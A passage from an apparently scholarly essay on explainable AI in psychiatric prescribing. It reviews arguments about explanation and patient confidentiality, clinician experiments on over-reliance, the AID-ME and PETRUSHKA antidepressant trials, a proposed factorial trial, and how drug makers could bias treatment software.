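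Giving patients information may not be enough, either. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, point out that consent in mental health care is a continuing conversation. They worry that a finished explanation leaves the patient passive, and that people in severe distress are quicker to treat information as an instruction. They are writing about chatbots that people use alone, so the worry is smaller when a doctor can discuss the advice with the patient.

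A second argument is that explanations help doctors catch errors. This assumes that the doctor has information the software lacks, that an explanation shows her where her judgement differs from the software's output, and that she has time to check. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations help mainly with systematic errors and much less with random ones. They describe a model that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients, and that did much worse elsewhere.

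Developers can look for that sort of mistake before any doctor uses the product. In the clinic, the easiest errors to catch are wrong facts, such as an alcohol figure that is three years out of date. A plain list of inputs would be enough to reveal such an error, although an attribution would help the doctor see which inputs are worth checking. The assumption about time is the weakest, because Amann and colleagues themselves say that doctors will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they disagree with the software.

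Patients may also need reasons in order to contest a decision. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, imagine a woman who needs opioids after surgery. She has taken them safely for over a decade for endometriosis pain, but a program rates her as at high risk of opioid use disorder, and her doctor believes it. She can't contest the score without knowing what it is based on. If she learned that it rested on prescriptions from three different doctors, for example, she could point out that all three worked at the same practice. For this she needs an explanation of her own result and a doctor who is willing to reconsider. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* similarly calls for disclosure and audits so that automated systems do not withhold needed care or override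 clinical judgment.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) reports a common argument from accountability, that doctors can't fairly be blamed for harm caused by output they had no means of assessing. But doctors already answer for prescribing drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Another solution is to move some of the liability to developers, as the American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2024) does for injuries that result when they fail to build in evidence-based practice and standards of care. The association also wants doctors to tell patients when AI is driving clinical decisions, and products to carry a risk label, but it does not ask for an explanation of each result.

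Finally, explanations might protect patients against hidden purposes, such as a vendor's wish to sell a sponsor's drug. Hildt uses Jenna Burrell's distinction between systems that are opaque because the owner keeps them secret, because the user lacks technical training, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Methods such as SHAP address only complexity. Even a faithful SHAP chart would not reveal that a company had raised its own drug's baseline score. To find that out, an outsider would need to see the list of drugs, the baselines, the weights and the funding source.

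Only the arguments about catching errors and contesting decisions clearly require an explanation of an individual result. The others mostly support openness about the system as a whole.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

Amann and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that an opaque system can be ethically acceptable if testing shows it performs well. Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it stabilises mood, and this is justified because it works. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

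On this view, a hospital should use software only for tasks it has been tested on, and should compare it with current practice in a trial. The hospital should not reject the more accurate of two models because nobody can interpret it. If the opaque model would spare five more patients in every hundred a drug that doesn't help them, choosing the interpretable one would harm those five.

Amann and colleagues reply that medicine's history of unexplained treatments does not justify doing without an explanation when one is available. That is true, but someone who puts accuracy first could agree. The two sides disagree only where providing an explanation makes the recommendations worse, and nobody has shown that it makes them much worse in software that uses questionnaires and ordinary records.

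A better reply is that an accurate model doesn't help patients if people ignore it. Hildt describes Danish software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cases than the dispatchers had, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. The alerts came without reasons. Reasons might have persuaded the dispatchers, but the trial didn't test this, and frequent false alarms could also explain why they took little notice.

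Another objection is that patients may be owed an explanation that current methods can't provide. McCradden and colleagues take this argument from a 2021 paper by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who held that there is no reliable computational way to tell whether a post hoc explanation reflects the individual patient or the model's general behaviour. A doctor who reads such an explanation as the reasons for one patient's prediction may therefore be wrong.

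Taken literally, this is too strong. In the invented example with two drugs, each contribution is specific to the patient, and anyone can check it against the formula. With a deep neural network, though, the doctor has no readable formula to check the explanation against. Ghassemi's objection is therefore a good one against post hoc explanations of opaque models but doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models.

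*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Experiments would have to show whether they do. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi would prefer doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong. A warning that the training data included few people over 75, for example, could be very useful and would reveal almost nothing about the patient.

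A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A CDSS leaves the decision to a clinician, so the case against autonomous systems doesn't seem to apply to it. However, the clinician's involvement is a weaker safeguard if busy clinicians accept whatever the software recommends.

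### What changes in psychiatry

The argument from accuracy works best when everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer, and psychiatrists often don't. Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026), in *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, note that overlapping symptoms and cultural differences make diagnostic labels unreliable. A model that agrees with such labels 90% of the time may only be repeating contested judgments. Chen and colleagues also cite models that predicted treatment outcomes in schizophrenia but did no better than chance on independent trials. They conclude that psychiatry urgently needs transparent, "glass-box" models.

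Psychiatry weakens the argument from accuracy, but it also makes explanations harder to check. McCradden and colleagues compare two cases. If software diagnoses a collapsed lung and its explanation highlights the patient's shoulder, a radiologist can see the mistake at once. If software predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality" as the reason, a psychiatrist can check whether the history is real. But she has no objective way to confirm that it is raising this patient's risk now, so the reason would look just as plausible if the prediction were wrong.

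An adult ADHD tool that Hildt describes avoids part of this problem. It combines a decision tree with written rules, and it refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist when the two disagree or the rules give no clear answer. Its explanations are in terms psychiatrists already use, such as interview scores and signs of an overlapping condition, so psychiatrists can dispute them. It was about 94% to 95% accurate in clinic tests. However, the rules came from national guidance and interviews with only one experienced clinician, so the tool may reflect that clinician's habits.

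Some psychiatric outcomes are less contested than others. Researchers can count how many patients stopped a drug, went into hospital or died. The argument from accuracy is nearly as strong for a tool that predicts one of these outcomes as it is in the rest of medicine, although people can still disagree about whether stopping a drug is a bad outcome. If a tool predicts diagnoses, a doctor first needs to know who assigned the labels and how. The vendor can publish this without exposing a patient, because it is a fact about the system.

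### Whether doctors meet the same standard

Doctors' own explanations may also be unreliable. A psychiatrist may say that she chose mirtazapine because the patient sleeps badly, when she prescribes it to nearly everyone. She may not realise this, since people easily find reasons for a decision after making it. Software is easier to examine than a psychiatrist in one respect, because a researcher can run it on 10,000 records, change one fact in each and see which recommendations change.

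If an explanation must be a true account of how a decision was made, doctors often fail to give one. But patients usually want a justification from a doctor instead. The doctor might say that the drug does well in trials, that it helps people sleep and that its main drawback is weight gain. The patient can question any of these reasons, and the doctor can change her mind.

A doctor could similarly justify using an opaque tool by saying that, in a trial, fewer patients stopped their drug when doctors used it. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it doesn't tell the patient why this drug suits her. A post hoc explanation appears to give that reason, and McCradden and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians tend to see explanations as a way to justify their decisions. This is a problem if the explanation is unfaithful, because the doctor then gives the patient a false reason backed by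 medical authority.

Explanations of a decision-support system's recommendations don't need to be better than those doctors can give for their own decisions. But the system needs more testing, because an error in a popular product recurs in every clinic that uses it, while one psychiatrist's bad habit affects only her own patients.

### The patient's own secrets

Some authors believe that explanation and privacy are bound to conflict. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) write in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that privacy and transparency have "opposite goals". Grant and Wischik (2020) argue in *Show Us the Data* that the law can't deliver both. A weaker claim is that some explanations disclose private facts to some of the people who receive them. Looking at how the disclosure happens helps to decide between the two claims.

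An explanation threatens confidentiality most directly when it names something sensitive about the patient. Part of this conflict is logical, and better encryption or mathematics will not remove that part. If the software recommended drug B because of a suicide attempt, a complete explanation has to mention the attempt.

However, telling someone a fact breaches confidentiality only if that person has no right to it. Datta and colleagues observe that people expect to have access to their own data, to keep it from others, and to understand how it affected decisions about them. When a doctor explains the recommendation to the woman who made the attempt, the explanation respects both her right to confidentiality and her right to understand the decision. But when the explanation reaches an insurer, an employer or a husband who opens her letters, her right to confidentiality conflicts with their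 wish for information, which is usually not a right. Who receives the explanation is an organisational matter that a clinic can control.

Sharing explanations within the treating team is a harder case. A patient may have told her psychiatrist about an overdose but not her family doctor, who later opens the software and finds the overdose listed as the main reason for a prescription. The family doctor needs to check the advice, since an overdose affects which drugs are safe to keep at home. The patient may still feel betrayed, so before she answers the questions, the clinic should tell her who will see the explanation.

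### Records the model learned from

An explanation can also disclose facts about the patients whose records trained the model. Grant and Wischik build their strong claim on this possibility, and the argument has four steps:

1. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Its code and its millions of weights describe it but do not explain it, much as a map of someone's neurons would not explain love.
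2. The only real answer to "why did I get this result?" is therefore that similar cases in the training data had similar results.
3. Someone who trusts the organisation may accept a general account, but someone who is suing it will demand proof that the account is true.
4. The proof requires the original data. A claimant who suspects that bias is hidden in the records will not accept a version with details removed.

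Grant and Wischik compare the last step to a trial with an anonymous jury, in which the defendant can't object to a prejudiced juror because he doesn't know who the jurors are.

The second step is false for simple models. The rule in the two-drug example explains why the software recommended B to a woman with a past suicide attempt, and anyone can understand it without seeing another patient's record. Earlier patients' records would help to show why the model gave a suicide attempt so much weight. That is a separate question, but a patient who thinks the weight is wrong could reasonably ask it.

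The fourth step is also too hasty. A claimant who suspects discrimination could ask an expert to run the software on pairs of invented patients who differ only in sex or ethnicity. This tests the software's behaviour directly and uses no real records. It wouldn't prove that the company had described its training data honestly, which somebody would have to check by examining the data. Grant and Wischik discuss letting a judge or another assessor do this in a closed setting. They call this perhaps more promising than anonymisation but point out that the people in the data have not necessarily consented to it. They are right that it intrudes on those people's privacy, but it does so much less than giving thousands of psychiatric records to the claimant's lawyers.

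This conflict is partly technical and partly about court procedure. It sets the right of the patient who wants an explanation against the rights of strangers, which she can't waive. Differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much any one record can affect what is released, offers the strangers some protection. Datta and colleagues warn that protecting unusual people this way involves a larger trade-off than protecting typical ones, which is a problem for a patient with a rare combination of diagnoses. Experiments are needed to determine how much private information real explanations reveal.

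### What relatives said in confidence

Psychiatric records often contain statements by relatives. Suppose a mother tells her son's psychiatrist, in confidence, that he has threatened her with a knife. The psychiatrist writes this down, and software that reads the notes rates the son as at high risk of violence and recommends closer supervision. If he asks why, the true answer is "threatened a family member with a weapon", and he will know that his mother reported it because only she saw it happen.

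Here the clinic can't solve the problem by showing the explanation only to the patient, because he is the person who must not see it. His right to understand and challenge a decision about his own care conflicts with his mother's confidentiality and possibly her safety. If her statement decided the result, the clinic can't fully explain the result to him without breaking a promise of secrecy to her.

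Psychiatrists faced this dilemma long before they had software. A psychiatrist can tell the son that she is worried about his safety and that of others, and think carefully about what else to say. A program that automatically prints the top three factors does not make that judgement. The clinic could keep relatives' statements out of the model, but its predictions might be worse. It could also require a clinician to review each explanation before the patient receives it. If the clinician removes something, she should tell the patient that the explanation is incomplete, although even this may make him suspect his mother.

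### Outsiders who see the record

Producing an explanation can also mean showing the patient's record to a third party. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers can explain every result without sending data anywhere. It loses that advantage if an outside company's language model writes the explanation, or if the vendor's engineers need the record to investigate a complaint. The American Psychiatric Association's *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence* advises clinicians to be especially cautious about entering any patient data into AI systems, partly because many platforms use data so broadly.

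The conflict between explanation and confidentiality is organisational, not inherent to explanation. The patient's confidentiality competes with the hospital's convenience and the vendor's commercial interests. In some cases the vendor creates the conflict by refusing to release its model, which forces the hospital to send patient records to the vendor's servers, first to get a recommendation and then to get the reasons for it. If the vendor let the hospital inspect the model and run it locally, the system would be more transparent and patients would have more privacy.

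### Whether explanation always costs privacy

The strong claim has clear counterexamples. The clinic in the two-drug example could publish its formula, the outcome it predicts, the number of patients in the training data and the name of the funder. If the training group was large, a reader would learn almost nothing about anyone in it. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* notes that this sort of general transparency does not usually involve sharing datasets, and that explaining a system's entire decision-making process is neither feasible nor necessary. A doctor could also go through the woman's result with her in private, using only facts she had told the doctor herself.

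Grant and Wischik's claim is more convincing if limited to hostile lawsuits over models that nobody can interpret, where a claimant may well have no other way to test what the company says. Such cases matter, but they cover only a small part of what doctors and patients mean when they ask for reasons.

The weak claim is true, and it applies even to some explanations that seem harmless. Publishing the two-drug rule exposes no patient by itself, but anyone who knows the rule and sees a patient's prescription can infer part of that patient's history. The clinic could prevent this by keeping the rule secret, but then patients and independent researchers would find it much harder to check whether the rule favours a sponsor's drug.

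## Experiments and clinical trials with prescribers

If explanations help doctors catch errors, doctors who see the reasons for a recommendation should reject bad advice more often than doctors who see only the recommendation. To test this, researchers have to give doctors bad advice on purpose, so they use invented patients. Clinical trials measure what happens to real patients, but the two main trials in depression each compared care with a tool to care without it. A tool can change prescribing even if nobody reads its reasons, so these comparisons don't show whether the explanations helped.

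### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

The most direct test in psychiatry is an online experiment from 2019, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). The participants were 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for a hypothetical patient in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, what looked like a machine-learning tool recommended a drug, and four of those recommendations were bad. One was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

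There was no real model, because the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. The screen always listed five drugs, each with a predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for three months and a risk of dropping out. When the advice was wrong, only the top drug was a poor choice. The advice came in four versions:

- no explanation;
- a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendations used the patient's diagnostic codes;
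- a feature-based explanation, which named four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed;
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

The placebo was there to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of what it says.

Five academic psychopharmacologists rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). A clinician's score for a patient was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician chose.

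| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All versions | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, while the tool's own top choices would have scored 0.667. The clinicians' two averages are nearly the same because wrong advice lowered scores about twice as much as correct advice raised them, but was given half as often. Scores with wrong advice were significantly lower than scores with no advice or with correct advice, but the gain from correct advice over no advice was not statistically significant.

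Over-reliance, or following bad advice, is a real danger, and Jacobs and colleagues stress it. By the experts' standard, though, the clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice. In scenarios where the recommendation was correct, a clinician who always followed it would have scored 1, but the average was 0.384. If clinicians treated a perfect tool the same way, it would barely improve their prescribing. Those who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Oddly, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the tool as more helpful.

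### Whether the explanation made wrong advice worse

The lowest score in the table, 0.262, is for wrong advice with a feature-based explanation. It is significantly lower than the 0.357 for no advice, but that gap includes the harm done by the wrong advice itself. To isolate the effect of the explanation, we have to compare 0.262 with the 0.298 for wrong advice without one, and Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the explanation types. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the explanation made bad advice more persuasive.

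There could still be a real effect, because each clinician saw wrong advice with a feature-based explanation only once, which makes the estimate imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.214 to 0.310). The heuristic-based version did best with wrong advice, at 0.327. A general rule about prescribing may give doctors something to check the recommendation against, but the result may also be due to chance.

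The experiment gives some evidence that explanations don't protect doctors from bad advice, since none of the four versions clearly did. Clinicians were about as confident when the advice had misled them (3.62 out of 5) as when they had no advice (3.67), and they rated the advice as about equally helpful whichever explanation came with it. A hospital therefore can't rely on its doctors' opinions of explanations to judge whether they work.

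All these numbers may be unreliable. An average of 0.357 means that psychiatrists typically chose something worse than a "fair" option, which is hard to believe of experienced prescribers. The five experts all worked in the northeastern United States and may have had their own habits. The researchers recruited participants over two days, mostly through social media. Participants received a $20 gift card for working through 17 similar scenarios, and some may have hurried. About 44% described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for this group in 2019.

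Even a diligent doctor can't question the invented patient in a vignette, doesn't know her from earlier visits and will never see whether the drug works. The standard in this experiment was agreement with experts, not patient outcomes. There was also no model for the explanations to describe faithfully, so the experiment can't show whether accurate explanations help more than inaccurate ones.

Over-reliance may also be worse in practice than it was in this experiment. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so nobody could learn to trust the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category for each case. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from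 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Choosing an antidepressant is a different task, but a good product for it also starts by being right most of the time, and doctors may then stop checking it.

### Labelling advice as coming from AI

Transparency includes telling doctors that a computer produced the advice. Researchers in Canada tested the effect of this on 83 psychiatrists and trainees, most of them from one large psychiatric hospital. The participants read notes from four visits by a hypothetical woman with depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. Both groups read the same text, but the researchers told one randomly chosen group that AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and told the other that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

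Participants rated all the material on a five-point scale, and some of it was deliberately wrong. One recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was working, and one summary left out the patient's side effects and the main stresses in her life.

Participants noticed the bad recommendations, rating them 1.80 on average, compared with 3.37 for good ones. They were much more lenient towards bad summaries, which they rated 2.95 on average, compared with 3.60 for good ones. The rating questions differed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the result is plausible. A reader can see that a recommendation is strange, but has to go back to the full note to notice that a summary omits something. This is a concern for prose explanations, which can easily mislead by leaving out a fact that mattered.

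The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations, which averaged 3.61 when participants thought a psychiatrist had written them and 3.13 when they thought AI had. For wrong recommendations, the label made no significant difference (1.86 and 1.75). The researchers had expected psychiatrists to prefer the AI. Honest labelling may therefore lead doctors to discount good advice from AI. However, the label's effect was not significantly larger for correct recommendations than for wrong ones (p = 0.079), so the label may lower all ratings a little.

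The participants only gave ratings and did not choose a treatment, and people can rate advice poorly and still follow it. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 compared with 3.52) but still prescribed worse drugs. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports the same pattern outside psychiatry, in a small experiment with mostly nurses. They trusted the wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them.

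### Telling doctors more about the tool

Most of the arguments for openness call only for a general account of how the system works. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more of this information changes decisions. They gave 420 American primary care physicians a vignette about a patient who might need either an SSRI for depression or a referral for ADHD. Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate, then read a short or a long description of an AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision.

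The recommendation had a large effect, judging by the share of physicians who changed their minds, but the length of the description made no difference.

| Physician's first judgement | Tool recommended treatment | Tool recommended no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |
| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |

Physicians changed their decisions much more readily when the tool recommended treatment than when it recommended against it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors fear legal liability if they reject an explicit recommendation to act. This pattern would benefit a vendor that wants more prescriptions. Some of the changes were noise, since 18.2% of the physicians who had decided against treatment changed their minds even when the tool agreed with them.

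Among physicians who had decided against treatment and then saw the tool recommend it, two thirds changed their decision, but only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without the tool. Many of them either didn't notice the tool's influence or didn't want to admit it. This weakens the safeguard of leaving the final decision to a clinician, because clinicians can't correct for an influence they are unaware of.

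Ryan and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were right, so we can't say that the physicians who changed their minds made a mistake. Taking a second opinion seriously is sensible in a borderline case. The result for the long description suggests that more general information about a tool doesn't make doctors more or less willing to follow it. It doesn't show how they would respond to an explanation of why the tool had reached its conclusion about this patient, because they didn't receive one.

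*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar effect of software errors. Clinicians with AI support were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right.

### Explanations written by language models

No published experiment seems to have tested language-model explanations on psychiatrists choosing a treatment. Studies of language models in this area have mostly compared the model with experts. *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression* (2025) reports that a language model agreed moderately well with experts and avoided contraindicated drugs. These results don't show how a prescriber would respond to the model's reasons.

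The nearest evidence comes from dermatology. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from pictures. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation from a language model or pictures of similar cases.

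The prediction alone improved the physicians' accuracy by 25.8%, and the prediction with a written explanation improved it by 17.7%. The difference wasn't significant, so adding the explanation did not clearly help or hurt accuracy. It did improve calibration, since physicians who read explanations were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. That could be useful in a clinic, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

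Lay people fared worse. When the AI was wrong, a prediction alone cut their accuracy by 14.6%, and a prediction with a written explanation cut it by 21.1%. They often became more confident as well. This matters in psychiatry because doctors increasingly discuss treatment options with patients, who are lay readers. A fluent explanation of a wrong recommendation could persuade a patient even if her doctor has doubts.

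The physicians' result may also be too optimistic for psychiatry. A doctor can check a mole for an irregular border, but McCradden and colleagues argue that psychiatric reasons are harder to verify. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises the wider clinical literature as showing that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

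### The AID-ME trial

Patients might still do better when their doctors have a tool, whatever the doctors think of its explanations. One trial that tested this used software from Aifred Health, a Montreal company. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the software gives treatment advice. A decision tree built from Canadian guidelines shows the clinician which options fit the patient's symptoms, progress and current treatment. Separately, a neural network trained on data from 9,042 patients in earlier studies predicts the chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations.

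When choosing a treatment, clinicians saw these options ranked by chance of remission, with a percentage for each. The same page listed guideline treatments for which the network had too little data to make a prediction. Clinicians could choose any treatment.

The trial randomly assigned 47 clinicians, 25 to the software and 22 to a comparison group. The comparison was demanding because clinicians in both groups were trained in the guidelines, and those without the software still received their patients' questionnaire results. Neither the patients nor the assessors who rated their depression knew which group the patients were in. Among the 61 patients analyzed, 12 of the 42 in the software group (28.6%) reached remission, compared with none of the 19 in the comparison group.

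That difference was significant (p = 0.012), but it depends heavily on there being no remissions in the comparison group. Benrimoh and colleagues say they would have expected about 10% of that group to reach remission, or 1.9 patients out of 19. If two had, the same test would have given p = 0.19, which is not significant. The test also treats patients as independent, but the trial randomised clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Most of the other measures also favoured the software group, but not conclusively. For example, symptoms fell by at least half in 40.5% of the software group and 15.8% of the comparison group (p = 0.06).

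The comparison group was small partly because the trial ran out of money after pandemic delays and stopped early. Recruitment was also uneven, with 53 patients entering the software group and 21 the comparison group. Clinicians knew whether they had the software, and those who had it may have been keener on the trial and followed their patients more closely. All the patients came from psychiatric services, so the trial provides no evidence about how the software works for family doctors.

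Aifred Health helped to design, supervise and fund the trial, and Benrimoh and many of his co-authors were employees or shareholders. These ties are common for a new product and don't make the result wrong, but they are a good reason for people with no stake in the company to repeat the trial, as Benrimoh and colleagues themselves recommend.

Even if the benefit is real, the neural network may not have caused it. Clinicians opened its predictions at 67% of first visits, 7% of second visits and almost never after that, because the company had designed the network for the start of treatment. But they used the guideline tree at most visits up to week 8. The tree could have helped by reminding them to raise a dose or change a drug that wasn't working.

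The predictions were also less personal than a ranked list with percentages suggests. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* reports that the network had a modest accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, and that it generally favoured escitalopram. If escitalopram comes first for most patients, the accurate explanation is usually that it did well in the training data. Citing a patient's past trauma or drinking would make the advice look more tailored than it was, and would disclose those facts for very little benefit.

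### The PETRUSHKA trial

The Oxford tool, PETRUSHKA, has better evidence and, unlike the Aifred network, takes account of what the patient wants. In the consultation Ostinelli and colleagues describe, the clinician first rules out any drugs that would be unsafe for the patient. The patient can choose to say, on her own device, which side effects she most wants to avoid. Her answers determine how the tool divides the third of the score that goes to side effects, but don't change the other two thirds. If she mainly fears weight gain, a drug that often causes it drops down the list.

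The doctor and patient then see the tool's top three drugs. Up to five blue dots show how strongly it recommends each drug, and numbers and bars show the chance of each side effect the patient chose. Each drug's name stays hidden until they pick it, which presumably stops them from choosing a familiar brand out of habit. The whole process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

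The tool uses sensitive inputs such as childhood maltreatment, but this display shows the patient a comparison of how the drugs would affect her. That gives her reasons to prefer one drug without showing her history on the screen. However, the display doesn't help the doctor notice when an input is out of date or wrong.

Cipriani and colleagues randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The main result was that 41 of 241 patients (17%) with PETRUSHKA had stopped their drug by eight weeks, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in risk runs from 12% to 56%, so the tool probably helps people stay on their drug, but the benefit could be small. Fewer patients stopped because of side effects with PETRUSHKA (9%) than in usual care (16%).

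The evidence on symptoms is weaker. The groups did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks the average PHQ-9 score was 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, but only 129 patients in each group contributed a score, about half of those eligible. If patients who still felt bad were more likely to drop out of the PETRUSHKA group than out of usual care, the tool would look better than it is. Patients also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Someone who helped choose a "personalised" drug may well feel more hopeful about it and keep taking it longer.

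The tool seems to work less well for psychiatrists than for family doctors, but the trial included too few psychiatric patients to establish a difference. In primary care, 36 of 226 PETRUSHKA patients and 66 of 234 usual-care patients stopped their drug. Subtracting these from the totals leaves only 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom five of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and three of 18 without it. Numbers that small are compatible with the tool being quite helpful or quite harmful in psychiatric clinics. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) cites an editorial by Gregory Simon that gives a plausible reason for a difference, which is that psychiatrists already know the newer drugs better.

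It isn't clear which part of PETRUSHKA produced the benefit. Patients treated with the tool mostly took mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while those treated without it mostly took sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. A printed list recommending the first three drugs might have achieved some of the same benefit without using any patient data. Gratzer (2026), a commentator who admired the trial, wonders whether its main lesson is the older one that patients do better when they have a say. In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani agreed that the trial can't separate the effect of better drug matching from that of shared decision-making, and said this would take a larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one.

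Neither trial varied the explanation. Within each trial, all the clinicians using the Aifred software, or all the doctors and patients using PETRUSHKA, had the same kind of display. A hospital could reasonably adopt PETRUSHKA in primary care because of its results, but those results aren't a reason to show anyone the facts behind a recommendation. There is currently no good evidence that showing these facts improves psychiatric prescribing, and only weak evidence that it makes prescribing worse.

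### A trial that would isolate the explanation

In a factorial trial, researchers vary two things at once and give each combination to a different group. Here they would vary the patient's preferences and the reasons for the recommendation.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights for side effects | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Patient's own weights | Group 3 | Group 4 |

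All four groups would get the tool's real recommendations. Researchers would compare groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 to find the effect of the reasons, and groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2 to find the effect of asking about preferences. They could also check whether reasons help more when the patient has stated her preferences.

The PETRUSHKA team, as quoted by Gratzer, ruled out a double-blind trial because a placebo tool would have had to give random recommendations, which could harm patients. The factorial trial avoids this ethical problem because nobody receives random advice. Groups 1 and 3 could see a general statement about the tool, similar to the placebo explanation that Jacobs and colleagues used, so that every doctor has something to read. Patients and assessors need not know which version a doctor is using.

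The trial should randomise clinics instead of patients, because a doctor who has learned from 20 explanations how the tool works will still know this when the next patient is assigned to the group without explanations. It would also have to be large. Suppose 17% of patients stop their drug when they and their doctors see only the recommendation, and 14% stop when they also see the reasons. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power takes about 4,600 patients. Randomising clinics raises the number to about 6,300 if each clinic contributes 20 patients whose outcomes are slightly correlated (0.02). Testing whether reasons change how often doctors accept the advice would take far fewer patients, about 700 to detect a fall from 70% to 60%, before adjusting for randomisation by clinic.

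Researchers can't ethically plant bad recommendations in real care, but they could study the mistakes already in patients' records. An independent reviewer could compare the system's inputs with what each patient says, for instance about her drinking, and count how often the doctor corrects an error before prescribing. The reviewer would report dangerous errors to the doctor immediately. Researchers could also test a version that lists the inputs without showing how much each one counted. If doctors correct just as many mistakes with this list, clinics would not need to print a ranking of the patient's most sensitive facts to help doctors correct errors.

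## Documented cases of commercial influence on treatment tools

A doctor can correct a wrong figure for a patient's alcohol use if it appears on the screen. She will find it much harder to notice that the software was designed to sell a drug, because every fact it shows about the patient may be true. For *An ethical assessment of professional opinions on concerns, chances, and limitations* (2024), Parchmann, Hansen and colleagues interviewed 19 experts in Germany and Austria about a planned hospital system. One head physician imagined a prosthetics company designing the system so that it always suggested a new hip, which is cruder than the influence in the documented cases.

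### Where a maker's interest can enter

Suppose the company that makes drug A pays for the two-drug software from the earlier example. It could ask the developers to predict the outcome on which A does best. If A makes people gain weight over a year but causes few problems in the first two months, predicting who will stop treatment within eight weeks would favor A. The company could leave out a cheap generic drug that does better than both A and B. It could also supply its own trials as training data and hold back the ones in which A did badly, so the developers might work honestly from a misleading sample. If the tool combines several outcomes, the company could ask the developers to give side effects less weight.

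A company selling drug A could influence prescribing without changing how the software scores drugs. Doctors in a hurry will probably look hardest at the first drug on a list, so putting A first whenever the scores are close would sell more of it. The timing of alerts matters too, because software that asks about symptoms more often will identify more people to treat.

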